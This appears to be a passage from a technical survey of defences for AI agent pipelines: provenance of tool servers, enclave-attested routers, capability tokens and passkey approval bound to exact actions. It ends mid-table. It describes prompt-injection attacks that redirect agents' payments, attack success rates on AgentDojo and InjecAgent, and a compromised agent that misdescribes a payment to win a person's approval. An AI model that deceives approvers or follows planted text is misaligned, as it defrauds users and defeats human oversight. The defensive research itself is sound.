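A December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, the developer of a computer-vision package, had already shown both a limit and a use of provenance. Nesbitt recounts that the first malicious releases came from the project's own workflow and carried valid signed statements. The attacker uploaded a later batch with a stolen token, and those releases had no such statements, which helped investigators separate the two routes. LiteLLM's signed malicious release of October 2026 resembled the first batch.

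### Fifteen versions of one pinned tool server

Signing the tool server's own package also does little to verify the packages it depends on. Over five weeks, the security firm Corelight found 15 different sets of dependencies under a single fixed version of an MCP server that ran on an administrator's workstation (Zorz, 2026, *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*). The configuration stayed the same, but 23 of the server's 69 packages changed version, including the cryptography library and the software kit that implements MCP.

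The administrator had pinned the server to an exact release in the configuration, but uvx, the program that launched it, did not always pin the dependencies. For one server, uvx ignored the developer's lockfile and fetched about 60 dependencies afresh from PyPI whenever it rebuilt the installation. Each rebuild could have picked up a hijacked release, even one that was online for less than an hour, as the malicious LiteLLM packages were in March. The servers on this workstation made more than 1,600 connections a week to 11 management systems, including the firewall, so malicious code in any dependency could have had considerable access.

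Corelight did not report malicious code in any of the 15 sets. Most of the changes were presumably ordinary updates, and some may have fixed security flaws. Corelight's evidence that the problem is common is a review of 35 tool servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own laboratory. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public registry at each launch, installation or image build. The sample is small, but users were told to install the servers this way.

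Corelight then froze five servers by pinning each one to a commit, installing it once from a lockfile with hashes, starting it directly instead of through a launcher, and turning off update checks. Over the next two weeks, the five servers started 457 times, and the list of installed packages always matched the first day's. The trial shows that freezing prevents unplanned updates, but it did not involve an attacker who tried to alter the installed files.

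Freezing also preserves old flaws. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages, including some important for security, were older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day. James Lagermann, who led the work, has the servers he maintains reviewed every night and updated the next morning if the review finds a vulnerability. An organisation that freezes its servers without similar maintenance would trade the risk of a malicious update for the risk of a known flaw.

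Some tool servers will never receive another update. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) describes research by Glow Labs on sessions in which coding agents installed or suggested abandoned servers. In 98 percent of those sessions, the agent appeared to have taken the server's name from its training data. The researchers found four serious flaws, one of which could let an attacker run any command on the developer's computer, but they had seen no attacks that used it. The abandoned packages had more than 17.3 million downloads from npm after July 2025. They came from the developer they named, so checking their origin would not have stopped anyone from installing them.

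### A router inside an enclave

Users of a hosted router never install its code, so they cannot directly check that it matches what the company published. Running the router in an enclave lets them check remotely. An enclave is a region of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest, so that even the machine's administrator cannot read or change what is inside. When the enclave starts, the platform computes a measurement, which is a hash of the software image loaded into it. The hardware then signs an attestation that contains the measurement.

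Xie and colleagues applied this idea to model routers in a system called AEGIS. They put only the part that handles prompts and responses inside an enclave, and left account selection, billing and management on the ordinary host. The prototype runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves.

The client must first decide which measurement to trust. The operator publishes the source code and build instructions, signs them together with the resulting measurement, and records the signed statement in a public log. The client, or a coding agent working for it, reviews the source, rebuilds the image and checks that the measurement matches. A client that does not want to rebuild the code can accept a measurement signed by someone it already trusts.

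At the start of each session, a small program on the client's computer sends the enclave a nonce. The enclave returns an attestation containing the nonce, the measurement and a hash of the certificate for the current encrypted connection. The nonce shows that the attestation is new. The certificate hash prevents the host from presenting a genuine enclave's attestation while receiving the data itself. If any of these values doesn't match, the program sends neither the prompt nor the router credential.

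Xie and colleagues consider this order essential. The closest existing system, an open-source gateway that also runs in an enclave, lets clients verify its work only after they have sent their data. A client might then detect an altered response, but it could not take back a password that the wrong code had already received.

Once the check succeeds, the enclave forwards the request to the model provider and returns the response, both byte for byte. The host still chooses a provider and account, but it can name only destinations listed in the measured image, so it cannot redirect the prompt to an address of its own.

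The researchers also proved a bound on the host's ability to tamper. Let *b* be the request the client sends and *b′* the request the provider receives. Let *r* be the provider's response and *r′* the response the client accepts. Then

Pr(*b′* ≠ *b* or *r′* ≠ *r*) ≤ *ε*(enclave) + *ε*(client link) + *ε*(provider link).

The first term on the right is an attacker's chance of making the enclave run its program incorrectly. The other two are the chances of breaking the encrypted connections on either side. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, all three are negligible. The proof also assumes that the program inside the enclave forwards messages unchanged. The researchers support that assumption with tests and code review, and leave a complete machine-checked proof to future work.

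Because the guarantee depends on review, the researchers kept the trusted program to 851 lines. By a broader count applied to both systems, AEGIS has 1,236 lines and the existing gateway has 10,434. To test whether a coding agent could do the review, they planted ten security errors, one at a time. OpenAI's Codex found eight and Anthropic's Claude Code found all ten, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. The researchers treat this as a pilot. Ten planted errors are weak evidence of how well an agent would find one that a skilled author had deliberately hidden.

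In their security tests, all four kinds of router attack from Liu and colleagues' study succeeded against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS. Because the host has no readable message to alter, the tests check the design more than they estimate a success rate.

AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, compared with about a second for a typical model call. The same relay program without an enclave added 3.7 milliseconds, so the enclave accounted for 2.0. Opening a session took another 12 milliseconds. The total overhead rose to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 for four megabytes. Performance is therefore a weak reason for a router operator to refuse this kind of protection, at least for ordinary text.

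AEGIS assumes that the provider and model are honest. It does not protect against physical attacks on the hardware or attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as memory access patterns. Researchers have used such attacks to break other enclaves, so a client has to trust Amazon's hardware as well as the 851 lines of code.

The host can also see the size and timing of encrypted messages. Xie and colleagues cite earlier work that reconstructed text from token lengths in a streamed response. They acknowledge that a router operator is better placed to do this than an outside eavesdropper, because every connection passes through the operator's machines. Padding messages inside the enclave could hide their sizes, but the prototype does not do this.

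For the Moreau Printing invoice, AEGIS would deliver the model's tool call to the orchestrator with the right account number. The hostile tool server could then replace that number as before. In principle the tool server could also run in an enclave, but it would be harder to review than a router, which can forward a message unchanged. The tool server has to turn the agent's arguments into a request that the payment service understands, and the reviewer would have to establish that this translation is always correct. Xie and colleagues similarly point out that when a router converts messages between formats, attestation can show that the conversion program ran, but not that the original message arrived intact.

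### Tool calls signed by the model provider

Liu and colleagues suggest an alternative in which model providers sign their responses. This needs no enclave at the router, but it does need the providers' cooperation, and in April 2026 Liu and colleagues found no provider that protected its responses this way. Xie and colleagues classify provider signatures as a defence that each provider must choose to adopt, and they designed AEGIS to work without changes by the provider.

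Besides working with today's providers, AEGIS protects the request on its way to the model, which a provider's signature cannot do. Coding agents may act on a tool call in a streamed response before the rest arrives, so a signature at the end would come too late to stop them. AEGIS protects each piece as it arrives. A provider could sign each complete tool call separately, but the agent would still have to wait for the signature before acting.

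Other parties can check a provider's signature later, which is an advantage over AEGIS for end-to-end authorization. AEGIS ties its protection to a live connection, so the client cannot pass the proof on. The orchestrator could forward a signed tool call to the payment service, which could detect the substitution in the invoice example by comparing the signed account number with the one in the tool server's request. This goes beyond what Liu and colleagues propose, since the agent does the checking in their design. It would also require payment services to recognise the signatures of every model provider their customers use.

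Even then, the payment service could verify only that a particular model had proposed the payment. A hostile orchestrator could ask the model to pay the attacker and obtain a genuine signature on the resulting tool call. Uncompromised software could produce the same result, as in Surapani and colleagues' example of a request to summarise invoices that ended in a payment. If the tool server there had perfect provenance, the router ran in an enclave and the provider signed the tool call, the payment service would have correct evidence but could not tell from it that the user had asked only for a summary.

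## Capability tokens that limit what a relay can do

If the user who wanted a summary had given the agent a token that permitted only reading the inbox, the payment service would have refused that payment, whichever relay was at fault.

A capability token is a credential that lists the actions it permits and their limits. A holder can narrow it before passing it on, which is called attenuation. The case for these tokens assumes that some relay will eventually fail, as signed and reviewed software already has. The endpoint applies the same limits to every request, so nobody needs to find out which relay failed. If each relay holds only the authority its task needs, an attacker who takes over a relay gains only that authority. At Mittwald, a stolen token limited to one project would have given access to only that project.

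### Limits that a holder can add but not remove

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a capability token that any holder can narrow without contacting the service that issued it. The token relies on HMAC, a hash of a message that only someone with the secret key can compute.

Suppose the payment service issues a macaroon to the person's software. It chooses a secret key *K*, gives the token an identifier and computes

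*sig*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*).

For each limit, the service or a later holder then computes

*sig*ᵢ = HMAC(*sig*ᵢ₋₁, *limit*ᵢ).

Each result becomes the key for the next step. The macaroon contains the identifier, the limits in plain text and only the last signature.

If the first limit is "payments only" and the second is "at most 500 euros", the orchestrator receives a token ending in *sig*₂. It adds a third limit, "only to Moreau Printing's account", computes *sig*₃ and passes the token on without *sig*₂. When a request arrives, the payment service starts from *K*, recomputes the signature over the listed limits, compares it with the one in the token and checks that the request meets every limit.

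The tool server can add a fourth limit because it has *sig*₃, the key needed to sign it. It cannot delete the third limit because it would then have to present *sig*₂, which it can neither recover from *sig*₃ nor compute without *K*. Adding "at most 5,000 euros" would have no effect because the earlier limit still applies.

López-Alt (2013), in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials*, proved this kind of construction secure under a definition that counts removing a limit as forgery. The definition lets attackers pool tokens from several holders, and counts them as successful only if they produce a valid token that is neither one they received nor a narrower version of one. The orchestrator in the example still has the token ending in *sig*₂, so an attacker who controls the orchestrator can use that token to avoid the third limit.

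A limit can also require evidence from an outside party, such as a service that screens requests for abuse. The holder who adds the limit picks a new key and encrypts it once for the outside party and once for the endpoint, using the macaroon's current signature as the encryption key for the endpoint's copy. When the outside party is satisfied, it uses the new key to issue a second macaroon. The endpoint accepts the request only if both macaroons verify.

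The scheme's weakness is that the endpoint needs *K* to verify a token, and anyone with *K* can create a token with no limits. This does little harm if the payment service alone holds the key, since it could move the money anyway. But if a company gives the same key to its payment service, mail server and database, an attacker who breaks into the mail server can forge tokens for all three.

### Verification with a public key

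Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) lists this risk as one reason for developing Biscuit, a capability token that endpoints verify with a public key. An attacker who broke into the mail server would then find nothing there that helps to issue tokens.

In the design proposed for Biscuit's second version, which RustRepo reproduces, a token is made of blocks, and each block has a signature that covers the next block's public key. The token also carries the last secret key. To add a limit, a holder creates a new key pair, writes the limit in a new block, and uses the carried secret key to sign the block and the new public key. The holder then passes on the token with the new secret key and withholds the old one. The endpoint checks the signatures in order, starting with the issuer's public key. The next holder cannot replace the last block because that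 would require the old secret key.

A holder can also seal the token to prevent further additions. According to the Haskell library's documentation on Hackage, a sealed token carries a final signature instead of the secret key that an open token carries. A relay can still use a sealed token, so sealing doesn't protect against a hostile relay.

Birgisson and colleagues chose HMAC largely for speed. They measured 2.8 microseconds for an HMAC and 458 for a signature with RSA, an older public-key method. Either is fast enough for agents, which wait seconds for a language model, so software support may matter more to a developer. Madden (2024) lists the lack of a standard among the reasons not to use macaroons, although macaroons can carry the usual fields of today's access tokens as limits. Biscuit has a common specification and libraries in several languages, and the Eclipse Foundation now hosts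 the project.

### What the token would have to say about the invoice

How well the token protects the Moreau Printing payment depends on which limits it contains and who added them. The table assumes that the payment service checks the token itself and does not accept a broader credential from the tool server instead.

| Limits on the token | If the tool server is hostile | If the orchestrator is hostile |
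|---|---|---|
| At most 500 euros, any payee | It can pay a stranger 480 euros | It can pay a stranger 480 euros |
| The same, but the orchestrator adds the payee and amount before passing it on | It can pay only Moreau Printing | It can use its broader copy to pay a stranger |
| Exactly 480 euros to Moreau Printing's account from the start | It can pay only Moreau Printing | It can pay only Moreau Printing |

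Only the last token protects against both relays, but whoever issues it must already know the amount and the account number. The person's bank may have a regular supplier's account on file, but for a new supplier, somebody has to read the number from the invoice and confirm it before the agent begins. That leaves the agent with less to do. For many tasks, the details can't be known in advance, such as the airline and price when someone asks an agent to find a cheap flight.

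Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, propose issuing tokens in stages. In their example, a person gives a coordinating agent a budget of $5,000 for a holiday in Paris. The coordinator lets a flight agent reserve seats costing up to $1,500, but not pay for them. Once the person has approved the whole plan, the coordinator revokes the reservation tokens and issues new ones that permit spending, with more precise amounts. This narrows the limits as the facts become known, but the person has to return before any money is spent.

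Even the exact token does not prevent replay. A relay can copy it, and the copy does not show whether the token has already been used, so the payment service has to record which tokens it has accepted.

### What existing tokens reveal about delegation

Many services already use OAuth, a standard under which an authorization server issues access tokens to applications. OAuth token exchange lets an agent delegate by sending its token to the authorization server and receiving a narrower one for the next agent, so every hop needs a network request.

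*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) objects that the new token has no record of the original chain of authorization. This seems too strong, since whether the token has that record depends on what the authorization server writes into it. *CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) built exchanged tokens for comparison, and these carried the history and grew with each delegation. In either case, the payment service would have to trust the authorization server's account of the chain, without separate evidence from each agent that delegated.

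Transaction tokens carry the original user's identity through a series of services that share an authorization server, usually inside one organisation. A draft version for agents adds fields that identify the agent and the person it acts for. The token shows the endpoint who started the request, which helps with accountability. According to Prakash, however, the draft has no rules for narrowing authority, so each service receives the same authority as the one before it. The draft also does not cover delegation between organisations, such as when a company's agent uses an outside payment service.

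A third kind of token works only for the holder of a particular key. In Subramanian and Sengupta's design, the endpoint sends the agent a random string, and the agent signs it to prove that it is the intended recipient. A thief who copies the token without the key cannot use it. The design keeps the key in a separate program, a "wallet", so that text planted in a document cannot cause the model to reveal it. Such a token identifies the agent making the request, but does not by itself identify earlier holders.

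Subramanian and Sengupta therefore link key-bound tokens into a chain, where each delegator gives the next agent a token tied to its own. The endpoint can then check that no agent granted more authority than it had.

### A signed record of every delegation

Three systems from 2026 adapt capability tokens to agents. In each case, the designers ran all the tests themselves.

Prakash published the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) in March. Its delegation tokens use Biscuit and add a named identity for each agent. The first block, or root, identifies the person or system that started the task and sets the permitted tools, a spending limit, an expiry time and a maximum number of delegations. Each agent that delegates appends a block, signed with its own key, that names the next agent, narrows the permissions and gives a reason. In Prakash's example, a person's system permits search and email with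 a limit of $5, and the orchestrator passes on only search, with a limit of $1. When the work is done, the last agent can append a completion block with a hash of the result and the cost.

An endpoint that receives such a token can see who delegated what to whom. A macaroon shows which limits apply but not who added them, since any holder could have done so. The completion block is less reliable because the agent reports on its own work. A hostile agent could sign a statement that it had paid Moreau Printing when it had not.

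Each block added 340 to 380 bytes, and verifying a token with five delegations took less than a millisecond. In a test with a live language model, AIP accounted for 2.35 milliseconds of a task that lasted 2.75 seconds.

AIP also rejected all 600 attacks that Prakash tried, but these were six attacks repeated 100 times each, and the repetitions add little evidence because the same software checks the same rule every time. An ordinary signed token also stopped four of the six: using a tool outside the permitted set, presenting an expired token, signing with the wrong key and altering the token. The other two, delegating too many times and leaving the reason blank, break rules that ordinary tokens do not have. The result is therefore better evidence that AIP enforces its own rules than that it is more secure. A hostile agent could pass the check for a blank reason by writing a false one.

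For the invoice, the choice of limits matters more than these tests. Prakash recommends a simple default policy format that checks the tool, budget, number of delegations and time. None of these checks restricts who gets paid, so a token in this format would allow the 480 euros to go to a stranger. More expressive formats allow other conditions, but the developer has to write them. The budget applies to each token separately, and AIP relies on other software to track an agent's total spending.

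AIP's rules for MCP also have the tool server verify the token. Prakash assumes that the verifier is honest, so this does not protect against the hostile tool server in the example. The payment service would have to verify the token as well.

### Choosing limits from a person's request

CAPMAS derives the permissions a task needs from the person's own words. The person logs in to a central identity service and submits a request, such as a question about the salary of a project's leader. A small language model compares the request with descriptions of every available operation and selects up to ten that seem relevant. The identity service puts these into a macaroon before any agent receives the task.

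Each agent then lists the permissions it is passing on. The identity service allows only what appears in every list, so an agent cannot regain a permission that an earlier one dropped. Before an endpoint acts, it has the identity service verify the macaroon. This avoids the risk of sharing the secret key, which never leaves the identity service, but it makes every action depend on that service.

Veski and colleagues tested the selection step on two collections of synthetic requests, with 1,217 and 3,176 operations. The step found every permission a request needed in 90.9 and 92.3 percent of cases. About three quarters of the permissions it granted were unnecessary. The system still withheld more than 99.5 percent of the permissions the task did not need, which is far better than giving agents all of a user's permissions.

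Tighter limits would make more tasks fail. On the smaller collection, with a maximum of three permissions, the system found all the needed permissions for only 67.7 percent of requests, and 40.2 percent of those it granted were unnecessary. With a maximum of 60, it found all the needed permissions for 96.9 percent of requests, but 95.4 percent of those it granted were unnecessary. These percentages count every unnecessary permission equally, although one to send money could be worse than nine to read a calendar.

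The researchers also report that narrowing a macaroon took about 0.01 milliseconds, 30 times faster than OAuth token exchange, which took about 0.30. Both are so fast that the computation time hardly matters. Avoiding a trip to the authorization server at each hop saves more time, and in a simulation with a 20-millisecond delay per network hop it roughly halved the time spent on delegation. In their working prototype, though, a request took 10.8 seconds, and calls to language models took about ten of those seconds.

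CAPMAS assumes that agents' code is not malicious and is designed mainly to contain models that misunderstand a request. A hostile agent could not remove limits from its macaroon, but it could write a more privileged agent's name into the delegation record. The researchers suggest having each agent sign its contribution. They measured a version of this that wraps each token inside the next, and its tokens approached two megabytes after 25 delegations. The wrapping, not the signatures, causes this growth, as AIP's small blocks show.

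Like AIP's default format, CAPMAS limits which operations an agent can perform, but not whom it can pay. The macaroon also includes the person's request, which a language model compares with the final action. That might catch a payment when the person had asked only for a summary. But if the person had written "pay the Moreau Printing invoice", the model could not detect a wrong account number from those words.

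### Checking where the payee came from

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) deals directly with the question of who gets paid. It places a policy engine and a gateway between the agent and its tool servers. The agent requests a new token for every tool call, and the policy engine issues one only if the call satisfies a policy written by the developer. Under the paper's banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once.

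The policy also marks the recipient as an argument whose origin must be checked. AGENTCAP records which values came from trusted sources, such as the user's instruction, and which came from untrusted ones, such as a retrieved document. If a recipient appears only in untrusted text, the policy engine does not issue a token. This check would have stopped the payment in the summary example, where the payee came only from an outsider's message.

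The researchers tested the system on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two benchmarks in which planted text tries to redirect an agent.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks without AGENTCAP | With AGENTCAP | Drop in completed tasks when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 3.9 points |
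| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 2.0 points |

Some of the remaining attacks only made the agent write something, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent. Others changed arguments the policy did not protect or used a source nobody had labelled as untrusted. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an earlier system called Progent, in which a model writes the policy during the task, stopped about as many attacks. It completed fewer of the users' tasks under attack, 59.6 percent compared with 74.9 percent, often because it blocked legitimate values its policy did not allow for.

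These are strong results for planted text, but each comes from a single run. The researchers wrote the AgentDojo policies from descriptions of the tools and the users' tasks, then froze them before testing. A developer who does not know what users will ask for may find it harder to write a policy that blocks attacks but allows legitimate work. The researchers did not study attackers who adapt to the defence, leaving that for future work.

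The Moreau Printing invoice also shows why it is difficult to judge a payee by its source. Unless the person types the account number, it comes from the invoice, which is an outside document. A policy that rejects account numbers from invoices would block the genuine payment, and one that accepts them would also allow payment on a forged invoice. A list of verified suppliers would solve this if somebody maintains it. AGENTCAP's gateway finishes its check before the tool server receives the call, so the hostile server could still replace the account number afterwards.

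### Harm from permitted calls

Prakash explicitly says that AIP does not prevent misuse within a token's limits or collusion between agents that stay within theirs. Narrower limits reduce this risk but cannot remove it, because a hostile relay can make any choice that a permission leaves to the agent.

Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination. An agent that can read customer records and send email can send the records to a stranger, and checking each token separately would not catch this. AGENTCAP lets a developer forbid such pairs within a session. A separate program checks the policy before deployment. For a customer-service agent with eight permissions, it checked all 28 pairs and found that six were prohibited and that none of the permitted pairs combined access to sensitive data with a way to send it out. It also found two conflicting rules that prevented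 the agent from ever obtaining its permission to delete a customer.

This works only for combinations that the developer has classified. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also leave tracking across sessions to future work, so an agent with persistent memory might read the records on Monday and send the email on Tuesday.

### Withdrawing a token

An endpoint that verifies a token without contacting anyone cannot learn that the issuer has since revoked it. Subramanian and Sengupta call revocation in this case extremely hard or even impossible, and would usually accept the delay of an online check. Docs.rs' *Biscuit authentication and authorization token* likewise leaves revocation to records kept outside the token. CAPMAS can revoke a macaroon immediately, but only because every endpoint already consults the identity service.

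The usual alternative is to make tokens expire quickly. Birgisson and colleagues suggest that macaroons could last only seconds, or require fresh proof from a revocation service. AIP's first version relies on tokens that last less than an hour, which still gives a compromised relay time to make a payment. An agent that runs overnight would need a person or service to keep renewing its token, and an attacker who controls that renewal effectively has a permanent credential.

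Kuri (2025), in *Vouchsafe*, tries to keep revocation offline by making each revocation a signed statement. The endpoint checks these statements together with the tokens and ignores any token that a valid statement revokes. This is useful where networks are unreliable, but the endpoint can only check statements it has received. If a hostile relay carries both, it can pass on the token and leave out the revocation. To prevent this, the issuer would need another route to the endpoint, which brings back some of the infrastructure that Kuri wants to avoid.

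### Who issues the first token

All of these schemes protect the limits set in the first token, so an attacker who can issue that token can choose the limits. In AIP's worked example, the key that signs the root block belongs to "the human's system". If that system is the orchestrator, or a laptop that the orchestrator's software controls, an attacker who compromises the orchestrator can sign a root token authorizing a payment of 480 euros to his own account. Every later agent can narrow that token correctly, and the payment service will find the whole chain valid.

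A separate issuer does not necessarily help. CAPMAS fixes the permissions before any agent receives the task, but an attacker who controls the program through which the person logs in could submit a different request. Subramanian and Sengupta acknowledge that the program people use to issue and revoke tokens is open to attack. They also point out that a bank would need to register the user's public key beforehand. The bank would then know which key to trust, but not whether the person knew what the key was signing.

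A macaroon can also be limited so that, as Birgisson and colleagues describe, it works only if the request comes with a message signed by a particular private key. If the payment service required this signature and the key were on a device that no relay controlled, a hostile orchestrator holding the token could not use it alone. The signed message would have to include the payee's account number to prevent the orchestrator from changing the payee.

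## A person's signature on the exact action

European payment law already requires something close to this. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) has a rule called dynamic linking for remote electronic payments that the payer has to authenticate. The payment service must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. Changing either invalidates the code, and the service may accept a code only once. The regulation doesn't prescribe a technology, but its recitals, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018), mention one-time passwords and digital signatures among the options.

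Suppose the person authenticates a payment of 480 euros to Moreau Printing and the tool server then changes the account number. The authentication code no longer matches the payee, so the payment service has to refuse the payment.

The rule has gaps that matter for agents. Payment services may skip authentication for remote payments of up to 30 euros, until the skipped payments total more than 100 euros or number more than five in a row. A hostile tool server might therefore send a stranger several small sums. For a batch of payments, the code covers the total and the list of payees but not how much each payee receives. The rule also doesn't cover emails, deleted files or changed records. A new directive and regulation will replace the rule's legal basis, the current payment services directive, according to Morrison Foerster's *PSD3 and the Payment Services Regulation*. Berryman (2026), in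 *Two EU sites, two clocks*, reports that the Council of the EU adopted its position on both on 29 October 2026.

Several recent designs extend dynamic linking to any important action. The endpoint acts only if a person has signed the action digest, a short hash of a standard written form of that exact action. Changing the payee of a payment, the recipient of an email or the name of a file changes the digest, so an approval is valid only for the action the person approved. This property is called approval binding.

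### From a tool call to a digest

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built and tested a design of this kind called Agent Step-Up. A gateway on a separate machine sits between the agent and everything it can affect. The gateway holds the credentials for mail servers, file systems and payment services, while the agent holds only a session token. To pay an invoice, for example, the agent has to send a request to the gateway.

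The gateway first writes the request in canonical form, so that the same data always produces the same text. Without this step, one program might put the amount before the currency and another might put it after. The two versions would mean the same thing but have different hashes, so a genuine approval could fail to match a genuine request. Agent Step-Up uses the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a published set of rules for writing JSON data in canonical form.

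The gateway also has to determine what the request refers to, which is harder than ordering its fields. It converts email addresses to lower case and file paths to full paths. When it runs the action itself, it also follows any link to the real file. It refuses any request containing an argument that isn't on the tool's fixed list. A payment can have only one amount and one currency, so an attacker can't add a second figure to confuse a check on the total.

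The resulting description, which the researchers call an effect descriptor, lists the tool, the kind of action, every argument and every recipient or account involved. It also identifies the user, the session and the agent, and gives an expiry time. The gateway computes the action digest

*h* = SHA-256(canonical form of the descriptor),

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function. The agent may send an explanation with its request, but the explanation is not part of the descriptor and has no effect on the digest.

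### Approval with a passkey

A policy then determines whether the gateway allows the action, refuses it or requests the person's approval. For example, the policy can require approval for the first payment to a recipient or for any payment above a threshold. If approval is required, the gateway stores the descriptor and gives the agent only a reference number.

The person opens a page that the gateway sends directly to their phone. The page shows a card that the gateway has made from the stored descriptor. For the invoice, the card would show a payment of 480 euros and the recipient's account number. Any explanation from the agent appears in a separate box with a warning that it may be false.

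To approve, the person uses a passkey, a private key that stays on the phone and that the phone uses only after checking a fingerprint, a face or a PIN. Websites normally use passkeys for logging in. The site sends a random value, called a challenge, and the phone signs it. Agent Step-Up replaces the random value with

*c* = SHA-256(canonical form of {label, *h*, reference number, nonce, *g*}).

The label marks the signature as an approval, which prevents its use for another purpose. If the person also agrees to similar actions in future, *g* is a digest of the limits on those actions. Otherwise it is empty. An ordinary passkey signature on *c* therefore commits the person's key to the exact payment, and the phone needs no special hardware. But the passkey signs the challenge without displaying it, so the person sees only what the page shows.

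The gateway checks the signature with the person's public key. When the agent returns with the reference number, the gateway marks the approval as used and carries out the action in the stored descriptor. If the agent also resends the arguments and their digest differs from *h*, the gateway refuses to act.

The gateway itself adds little delay. On a laptop, it took a median of 3.5 milliseconds to process a request that needed approval and 3.4 milliseconds to check the passkey signature, not counting network delays or the time a person takes to decide.

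### The invoice with a changed payee

Whether Agent Step-Up stops the fraud on the Moreau Printing invoice depends on where the attacker changes the account number.

| Where the account number changes | Result |
|---|---|
| Before the request reaches the gateway | The card shows the attacker's account. Every signature check passes if the person approves |
| In the arguments the agent sends again after approval | The new digest differs from *h*, and the gateway refuses |
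| Between the gateway and the payment service | No check detects the change if the service relies on the gateway's ordinary credential |
| Between the gateway and the payment service, when the service requires a token containing *h* | The digest of the altered request differs from *h*, and the payment service refuses |

In the first case, only the person can stop the payment. The card helps by flagging recipients the person has never paid before. That warning should look suspicious if Moreau Printing is an established supplier, but if this is its first invoice, the genuine account would trigger the same warning.

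The third case is closest to the original example, where the hostile tool server writes the final request. Kodathala and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the gateway acts on the payment service directly, with no tool server in between. As an alternative, they offer the token in the last row. The gateway signs this short-lived token, which contains *h*, the name of the service and a nonce. The payment service computes the digest of the request it received and compares it with the one in the token. This requires changes at the payment service, which has to use the same canonical form as the gateway.

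The gateway is itself a relay, and the researchers assume that no attacker controls it. An attacker who did could sign a token for any payment. To guard against this, the payment service would have to check the person's own signature, which is possible in principle if the service has the person's public key and the details used to create the challenge.

### Seven properties of a sound approval

Kodathala and colleagues argue that an approval protects an action only if an attacker who controls the agent cannot produce it, and only if it covers exactly the action that takes place. They develop this into seven properties:

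1. Nothing the agent controls can read, forge, answer, cover up or reuse the approval.
2. The action that takes place is the one whose digest the person's key signed.
3. An approval expires, and it leads to one execution at most.
4. Trusted software produces the card from the action itself, apart from the agent's explanation, which it labels as untrusted. Two different actions never produce the same card.
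5. Anyone who has the person's public key can verify that the person's device signed the digest.
6. Permission for similar actions covers only those that match the approved one in every argument, except where the signed limits allow some variation.
7. An agent can't obtain approval by asking again and again.

The second property, approval binding, would be of little use without the first, because an agent that could operate the passkey could sign any action. The fourth property matters because a signature on the right digest doesn't protect the person if the card showed them a different action.

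### A proof that depends on three assumptions

The researchers modelled the design in Tamarin, a program that either proves a property of a security protocol or finds an attack that breaks it. The agent in the model is completely hostile. It chooses every request and explanation, sees every signature and can send any message to the gateway. The proofs cover any number of sessions and rely on three assumptions, which the researchers call hypotheses:

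- The person decides from the trusted part of the card, not from the agent's explanation.
- Only the owner of the device can register the first passkey for an account.
- The page that requests the signature shows the same action that the passkey signs.

Without any of the three assumptions, Tamarin proved that an approval leads to at most one execution. With only the second, it proved that the person's device had signed the digest of every action that took place after an approval. Proving that the person had approved the action requires all three. When the researchers removed the assumptions one at a time, Tamarin found an attack in each case.

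Without the first assumption, a signature can be valid even though the person did not want the action it authorizes. In this attack, the agent requests a payment of 500 to an attacker but describes it as a payment of 5 to Alice. The person believes the description and approves. Every guarantee about the signature still holds, because the device signed the digest of the payment of 500.

The model contains 53 lemmas, or formal statements to check, and Tamarin returned the expected verdict on all of them. Many of the lemmas concern weaker designs rather than Agent Step-Up itself, and for some of those the expected verdict was an attack. These failures show what each part of the design contributes. If the gateway doesn't mark approvals as used, an approval can work twice, but the other main guarantees still hold. If a secret key shared with the gateway replaces the passkey, the only main guarantee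 lost is that an outsider can verify who approved.

The proof covers the protocol, not the roughly 5,600 lines of Python that implement the gateway. It assumes that the gateway is honest apart from the page it displays and that no two actions have the same hash. The researchers tested the software separately, checking among other things whether different actions always produce different cards.

### Binding against substitution and replay

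Kodathala and colleagues also ran 27,108 scripted trials. A compromised agent tried 28 attack variants against nine ways of handling approval, from no approval to the full design. Software simulated the person, and a mock ledger recorded which actions took place.

Binding approval to a specific action made the clearest difference against attacks that happen after the person has approved. When approval covered a whole session, the agent succeeded every time at changing the arguments, reusing an approval and extending permission for similar actions to a new recipient. Agent Step-Up blocked all three attacks every time. One-time codes did not prevent substitution, because a code contains no information about the action it unlocks.

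The researchers describe this outcome as expected, and repeating the trials adds little to it, as in Prakash's tests of AIP. The trials are still useful evidence that the software works as designed. They are weaker evidence of how it would handle attackers who combine several techniques or invent new ones, since the scripted agent used one technique at a time.

Another experiment used 609 pairs from the AgentDojo benchmark, each with a legitimate task and an attack. The agent requests the harmful action before anyone has approved it, so binding alone can't prevent the harm, and the result depends on whether the approver notices something wrong. Even with a simulated approver that compared the whole card with the user's task, 3 percent of the attacks got through, all using actions that the gateway's policy allowed without asking for approval.

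Binding did not prevent any of the 97 legitimate AgentDojo tasks from finishing in tests with simulated approvers, and tasks averaged 0.75 approval requests each.

### What other approval designs lack

Agent Step-Up mostly combines existing ideas, as its designers acknowledge. The closest earlier proposal, a protocol called SUDP, already has a passkey sign each operation and accepts each approval only once, but nobody had evaluated it experimentally. Kodathala and colleagues consider the attacks and measurements their main contribution. They checked several kinds of approval against the seven properties, some by running the software and others by reading specifications or code.

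| Design | How approval works | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
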